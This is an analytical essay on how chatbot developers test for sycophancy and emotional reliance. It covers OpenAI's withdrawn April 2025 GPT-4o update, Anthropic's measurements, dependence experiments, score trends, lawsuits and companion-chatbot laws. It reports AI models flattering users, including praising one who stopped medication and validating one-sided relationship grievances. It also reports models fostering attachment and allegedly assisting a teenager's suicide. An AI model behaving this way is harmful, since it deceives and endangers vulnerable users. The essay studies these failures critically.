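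Attachment can be harmless. Patients become attached to good nurses, and a lonely person may be better off with a chatbot than with nobody. It matters more whether people can leave freely and whether they keep up their other relationships. *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other* recommends that chatbots let conversations end naturally, show no jealousy or distress when a user leaves, and offer clear ways to delete memories. None of the 42 detailed skills in CompanionBench concerns letting a user leave. Its conversations all last exactly 20 turns, so the simulated user never tries to leave.

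Critics also object that a machine which feels nothing can only simulate care, however well it scores on tests. A system could in principle do much of what Tronto counts as care without feeling anything, and someone who needs reminders to take pills may not mind. The objection is stronger for companionship, because people who seek it want, in part, to matter to someone. Ifländer and colleagues regard the imbalance between user and machine as a source of harm, because the user brings real emotional needs and bears the burdens of the relationship alone.

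Researchers could test whether a chatbot provides useful care or manufactures attachment by following real users for months and comparing them with people who used a different version. They would record whether users' problems improved, how often users saw friends, and what the chatbot did when users tried to stop using it. Hackenburg and colleagues have already used random assignment and a long follow-up to study persuasion. Outside researchers studying companionship would usually need the company's help, because the company controls the versions.

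## What happened when sycophancy and emotional reliance were not tested

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model at the time, without a release test for sycophancy. It withdrew the update within days because the model flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trained the update, which checks it ran and why it went ahead. Outsiders can't verify most of this account, but it includes several admissions the company could have left out.

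### What changed in training

OpenAI updates a model by training it further, first on examples of good replies. Then, in a stage called reinforcement learning, the model writes its own replies and OpenAI scores them using several reward signals. Training makes high-scoring replies more likely. Some signals reflect whether a reply is correct or safe and others whether users like it, so the outcome depends on how OpenAI weights the signals.

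The April update combined several changes, including new ways to use people's feedback, the model's memory of earlier conversations, and more recent data. Each had looked good when OpenAI tested it alone. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check".

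The invented scores below show how this can happen. A user wants to put his savings into a doubtful business, and the model can either point out the risks or call the plan brilliant.

| Reply | Main signal | Thumbs signal | Total if thumbs count for 30% | Total if thumbs count for 40% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points out the risks | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Calls the plan brilliant | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.62 | 0.66 |

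Raising the weight from 30 to 40 per cent switches training from favouring the candid reply to favouring the flattering one, although nobody decided that flattery was good. These percentages are illustrative, as OpenAI did not give its real weights.

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, staff could see from early use and users' complaints that something was wrong. They changed the system prompt that night and on Monday began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

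ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects some of their reports. One user wrote that they had stopped taking their medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT answered that it was proud of them for "speaking your truth". Another said that after an hour ChatGPT insisted they were a divine messenger. These reports can't show how common such replies were.

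### Why the checks passed the update

OpenAI describes four main kinds of check before a release. It reports how the April update did on three of them.

| Check | What it covers | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Automated tests | Mathematics, coding, chat quality, personality, general usefulness | "Generally looked good" |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Whether replies feel helpful, respectful and in line with the Model Spec | Some testers thought the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
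| Safety tests | Mostly help for malicious users; also answers about suicide and health | Not reported |
| Trial with a small number of users | Thumbs ratings, preferences between replies, patterns of use | Users seemed to like the model |

The trial was unlikely to catch the fault because OpenAI had both trained and judged the model partly on thumbs ratings. A model that had learned to please people would do well in both training and the trial. Tronto's doubt about asking patients whether they were satisfied with their nurses also applies, since a person can enjoy a reply that does them no good. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time.

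The safety tests mainly covered attackers who want help with something dangerous, rather than people who want praise for a bad idea.

The expert testers came closest to noticing the problem. OpenAI had not asked them to look for sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in the model's tone and style. The company gave more weight to the good results from the automated tests and the trial than to the testers' impressions, a decision it later called "the wrong call". The programmer Simon Willison, who followed the episode on his blog, thought overruling the testers was the biggest mistake.

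### A known concern without a test

OpenAI knew about the risk. Staff had discussed sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", and the company's Model Spec included a rule against it. Its researchers were also studying emotional reliance and had published a large study of it with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in March 2025. But none of this work was part of the release process, so OpenAI had no sycophancy score that could have stopped the update.

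The missing test therefore shows what OpenAI had put first, not that its staff were indifferent. OpenAI wrote that personal advice "wasn't a primary focus" at the time, and that it reviewed a model's general behaviour less formally than the dangers it tracked. This weakness extended beyond social skills, as OpenAI also used its tests for hallucination and deception mainly to follow progress, not to block a release.

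Georgetown Law suspects that commercial pressure caused the failure. In its brief, it notes that OpenAI had, according to the Financial Times, cut the time and money it spent on safety testing, and that many of the company's safety researchers had left. These facts are consistent with OpenAI rushing, but they don't show that rushing caused this failure. Many of those researchers worked on the dangers of much more powerful AI, and nobody has published an internal message about skipping a sycophancy test to save time.

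The missing test is to blame only if a feasible test would have caught the fault. The Georgetown brief lists two public sets of test questions on sycophancy. One mostly checks whether a model adopts the user's stated opinions on subjects such as politics and philosophy, so it might have missed a model that cheered on someone who had stopped taking medication. But the fault was obvious to users within two days, and OpenAI built a test within months. Its August 2025 system card for GPT-5 reported sycophancy scores of 0.052 for the new model and 0.145 for GPT-4o, where lower is better.

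A sycophancy score might not have changed OpenAI's decision, since the company released the update despite a warning from its testers. A bad score would have been harder to dismiss than the testers' impressions, but OpenAI would still have had to weigh it against the fact that users liked the model.

### Counting distress and dependence

In October 2025, OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* gave the company's first estimates of the percentage of users who show signs of trouble. Platformer, a technology newsletter, converted the percentages into numbers of people, using the more than 800 million who by then used ChatGPT each week.

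| Sign in a given week | Share of users | Approximate number of people |
|---|---|---|
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million |

A company that looked only at typical conversations could miss the problem, because it affects a small percentage of users, even though that is a large number of people. Rare signs are also hard to count. Suppose 1,500 people in a million are unhealthily attached to a chatbot, and a detector catches 90 per cent of them but also flags 0.1 per cent of everyone else. It would flag 1,350 people correctly and about 1,000 by mistake, so more than two in five of its flags would be wrong. OpenAI warns that its estimates may change materially for reasons like this.

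The figures don't show that ChatGPT caused anyone's distress. Many people had suicidal thoughts or psychosis before chatbots existed, and some people may turn to a chatbot because they are already ill. Attachment to ChatGPT, by contrast, can't exist without the product, but OpenAI's estimate doesn't measure how many attached users are worse off for it.

To check its scoring, OpenAI also had psychiatrists and psychologists review more than 1,800 replies in serious situations. Pairs of them agreed on whether a reply was desirable only 71 to 77 per cent of the time, so a score of 97 per cent shows that a model follows OpenAI's rules, not that it meets a standard all clinicians share.

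### Flattery in personal advice

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) measured sycophancy in ordinary use. The researchers randomly sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026 and kept about 639,000 from different users. In roughly 38,000 of these, people asked what they should do in their own lives. An automated grader then judged whether Claude had pushed back where it should have, kept to its view under pressure and praised ideas only as much as they deserved.

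It found sycophancy in 9 per cent of these conversations overall, but in 25 per cent of those about relationships and 38 per cent of those about spirituality. Typical failures included agreeing that someone's partner was in the wrong after hearing only one side, and helping a user read romantic interest into ordinary friendliness.

An average over all subjects would have hidden this, just as a nursing candidate's total test score can hide an inability to comfort patients. The study also contradicts a simple version of the claim that developers ignore relational faults, because Anthropic looked for one in its own product, found it and published the figures.

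Anthropic's researchers noticed that users argue with Claude more often about relationships, in 21 per cent of conversations compared with 15 per cent elsewhere. Claude was sycophantic in 18 per cent of the conversations where users pushed back and in 9 per cent of those where they didn't. However, this explains little of the gap. If relationships differed from other subjects only in how often users argued, the expected rate would be

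0.21 × 18% + 0.79 × 9% ≈ 11%

and not 25 per cent. Hearing only one side of a quarrel probably matters more, and so may the grader, because it is hard even for people to say when sympathy becomes flattery.

The grader was a Claude model, and Anthropic's staff checked only a small subset of its judgments by hand. The researchers also couldn't see what happened after a conversation ended. A user who was told that her husband was "definitely gaslighting" her may have left him, or she may have shown the reply to a friend who dismissed it. In 22 per cent of conversations, people mentioned that they had also turned to family, friends, professionals or other sources.

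### Effects on relationships and loneliness

Experiments give better evidence of what sycophancy does to people. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues compared 11 language models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often. The first version of the paper, from 2025, also reports two experiments with 1,604 people. In one, participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model that was either sycophantic or not.

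People who talked to the sycophantic model became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the conflict. They also rated its replies as better, trusted it more and were more willing to use it again. A trial based on what users like would therefore have favoured the model that made them less likely to apologise, and this same pattern misled OpenAI in April 2025. The experiments only measured what people intended to do soon after a conversation, so we can't tell from them how many friendships end because of sycophancy.

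The analysis of 391,000 messages that Ifländer and colleagues cite is a study by Moore and colleagues of just 19 people who said that chatbots had harmed them. Many of the 19 belonged to a support group. The study is much narrower than the message count suggests, but it can show in detail how a conversation goes wrong.

In their logs, declarations of romantic interest and claims by the chatbot to be sentient were more common in longer conversations. Such messages may keep people talking, or people who talk for a long time may be more likely to bring up these topics.

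OpenAI's study with MIT had two parts. In one, researchers analysed about 3 million voice conversations from 6,000 heavy users and surveyed 4,076 people, according to *Chatbot Use Creates Emotional Bonds*. In the other, a trial, Fang and colleagues recruited 981 people to use ChatGPT every day for a month and randomly assigned them to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. In The New York Times' *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, one researcher said the work was like "going into the darkness" because the company had never studied the subject before.

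Voice made no difference to how people fared, though the researchers had expected it to. The heaviest users fared worst, but the researchers had not assigned anyone to heavy use, so lonely people may have chosen to talk to ChatGPT more. Because everyone in the trial used ChatGPT, the trial also can't show how they would have felt without it.

Other trials found benefits. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness*, De Freitas and colleagues reported that people felt less lonely after talking to an AI companion, about as much as after talking to another person, and that the benefit recurred over a week of daily use. Heinz and colleagues (2025) tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot they had designed, in a trial of 210 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. After four weeks, its users' symptoms of depression had fallen by 51 per cent on average, more than those of people on a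 waiting list.

These results are compatible with the evidence of harm. Clinical researchers designed Therabot and monitored its conversations, while the people in Moore's study had used ordinary chatbots for months. Conversations that relieve loneliness in the short term may also make it easier to stay home later, and a one-week study is too short to show that.

### Whether measured problems get fixed

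OpenAI's first test scores for emotional reliance suggest that measurement can lead to quick improvement. The August 2025 version of ChatGPT's default model complied with the company's rules in 50.7 per cent of difficult test conversations, and the version released on 3 October complied in 97.6 per cent. OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* had already described GPT-5 as better than GPT-4o at avoiding unhealthy reliance. That may have been true, but until the new test existed, nobody could see how much room for improvement remained.

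Part of this gain arose because OpenAI built the test around cases that its models were getting wrong, so the August model was bound to do badly. OpenAI also trained the new model on the same definitions of a good reply that it used to grade the answers. Clinicians found a smaller improvement. They judged that the new model gave 42 per cent fewer undesirable replies about emotional reliance than GPT-4o, while the automated test found about 95 per cent fewer violations than for the August model. Because the two comparisons use different older models, the gap is only weak evidence that the automated score overstates the progress.

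Later scores went both down and up. Each row below compares two models using figures from a single document.

| Document | Older and newer model | Emotional reliance | Mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | GPT-5 Instant, August and October versions | 0.507 → 0.976 | 0.273 → 0.926 |
| November 2025 | GPT-5 Instant (October) and GPT-5.1 Instant | 0.986 → 0.945 | 0.944 → 0.883 |
| May 2026 | GPT-5.3 Instant and GPT-5.5 Instant | 0.995 → 0.963 | 1.000 → 0.999 |
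| August 2026 | GPT-5.5 Instant, original and June versions | 0.965 → 0.989 | 0.996 → 0.991 |

The first two rows come from tests that grade only the last reply in a fixed conversation, and the other two come from OpenAI's simulated users. Scores from different documents are a poor guide to progress because OpenAI revises its tests and graders and sometimes retests a later version of a model under the same name. For example, it gave the August 2025 model 0.507 for emotional reliance in October and 0.688 in November.

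The November figures come from OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025). OpenAI described GPT-5.1 Instant as more conversational than its predecessor, and early measurements among real users suggested a slight increase in unhealthy reliance, though with low statistical confidence. OpenAI saw this result, released the model and said it would investigate, so better test coverage alone would not have changed the outcome. The new model was still far better than the one from August.

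Six months earlier, OpenAI had promised to treat behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch, even if it could not measure them perfectly. Because it has no release threshold for emotional reliance, outsiders can't tell whether it broke that promise or reasonably judged a small decline to be noise.

The same addendum shows that fixing a problem in one model may not fix it in another. OpenAI had concentrated on GPT-5 Instant, the default model that most people used, and its October version scored 0.944 on the mental health test. GPT-5 Thinking, the slower model that reasons before it answers, scored only 0.466. GPT-5.1 Thinking improved to 0.684.

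Self-harm scores followed a similar course, rising from 0.839 for the original GPT-5.5 Instant to 0.967 for its June version. The August model then lost about half of that gain. In September, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra did better than the August model's family on self-harm, emotional reliance and mental health. Problems can return in later models even when a company tests for them, but continued testing gives the company a chance to notice.

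Sycophancy has become harder for outsiders to track. Neither OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) nor the card for the August 2026 update has a section on it, although it was the original problem. OpenAI may still test for it privately.

Anthropic also changed its training in response to its figures. Its researchers made up conversations about relationships based on the ways users push back, had Claude write two replies to each, and used another copy of Claude to grade them. To test the new models, they took real conversations in which earlier versions had been sycophantic and had the new models continue from the middle, as though they had written the earlier replies. In this test, Opus 4.7 was sycophantic about relationships half as often as Opus 4.6, and it was less sycophantic on other subjects too. Anthropic doesn't claim that the new training caused the change, because much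 else differed between the two models.

In a more controlled study from August 2026, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents at Anthropic work as researchers on ten measurable faults in small open models, including deception and sycophancy. The agents reduced all ten, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced human researchers. So once a fault has a reliable score, agents can do much of the work of reducing it. This makes the choice of what to score more important, because these agents need a score to work toward. The study doesn't show that the same methods would work on a harm that takes months to appear, or on the largest models.

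### What a better score can miss

A model can improve on a test and still fail in the most important conversations. OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards work best in short exchanges and can weaken as a conversation gets longer. It later created a set of long, difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and estimated that its newest models remained over 95 per cent reliable in them.

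Outside testers have been less reassured. Common Sense Media (2025), a group that reviews technology for families, found that chatbots that handled single mental health questions well often failed teenagers in longer conversations. The company Mpathic had 50 licensed clinicians design 300 role plays about suicide, each 10 to 15 turns long. Axios' *AI chatbots struggle with subtle mental health cues* (2026) reports that in these role plays, the six leading models mostly avoided dangerous answers but struggled when signs of risk were subtle or emerged slowly.

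*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) compared GPT-4o and GPT-5 in 14 scenarios of 20 turns each, which two research assistants graded turn by turn. The updated models still behaved badly to a substantial degree. Conversations with nearly the same average score also developed very differently. For example, if a grader rates how much each reply feeds a delusion on a scale of 0 to 4, a chatbot that scores 2 every time has the same average as one that climbs steadily from 0 to 4, but the second leaves the user much worse off.

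The researchers also tested the same version of a model twice through OpenAI's API, two months apart, and its behaviour reversed completely. A test result may therefore describe a model that no longer exists. This is a problem especially for outsiders, because the company can change a model without telling them.

OpenAI's use of simulated users addresses part of this criticism, but its safeguard for risks that build up across several conversations still covers only self-harm and violence. OpenAI says it may try similar methods in biology and cybersecurity but does not mention emotional reliance, which is more likely than risks in either field to develop over many separate conversations.

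### Lawsuits and companion-chatbot laws

Companies were acting on more than test results. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who had died by suicide, sued OpenAI. According to Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed*, they alleged that ChatGPT, after months of encouragement, had advised him on how to proceed and offered to help with a note. OpenAI published its new tests for emotional reliance and mental health two months after the lawsuit.

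The timing suggests that the lawsuit helped, but it can't be the whole explanation. OpenAI had promised tests for sycophancy in May, and when it released GPT-5 earlier that August, before the Raines sued, it said it was working on better tests for emotional distress. The lawsuit may have sped up this work or made the company more willing to publish it.

State governments followed in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI in June, and eight more state attorneys general sued on 14 October, according to Tech Policy Press's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. They allege that the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not. They also allege that ChatGPT encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and assisted or failed to discourage suicide and violence. OpenAI replied that it has "industry-leading age-specific protections" and wants to work with the states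 on rules for the whole industry. No court has decided whether the allegations are true.

Lawsuits could encourage testing, because a company that can show it looked for a danger and reduced it has a better defence than one that never looked. But bad scores can also become evidence that the company knew about the danger, which gives its lawyers a reason to prefer fewer written results. So far, this risk has not stopped OpenAI from publishing scores that fell.

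Laws on companion chatbots require little measurement. New York's law, in force since November 2025, makes companies look for signs of suicidal thoughts, refer users to crisis services and regularly remind them that they are not talking to a person. California's SB 243, which took effect in January 2026, has similar rules and adds reminders for minors to take a break. From July 2027, it also requires companies to report each year how many times they referred users to crisis services and how they detect and respond to suicidal thoughts. China's 2026 rules do address overdependence.

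The American laws don't require a test for sycophancy or dependence. The count of referrals that California will collect is hard to interpret, because a rise could mean that more users were in danger or that the company had become better at noticing them. To tell which, the state would need to know how many users in danger the company missed, and the law doesn't require companies to report that.
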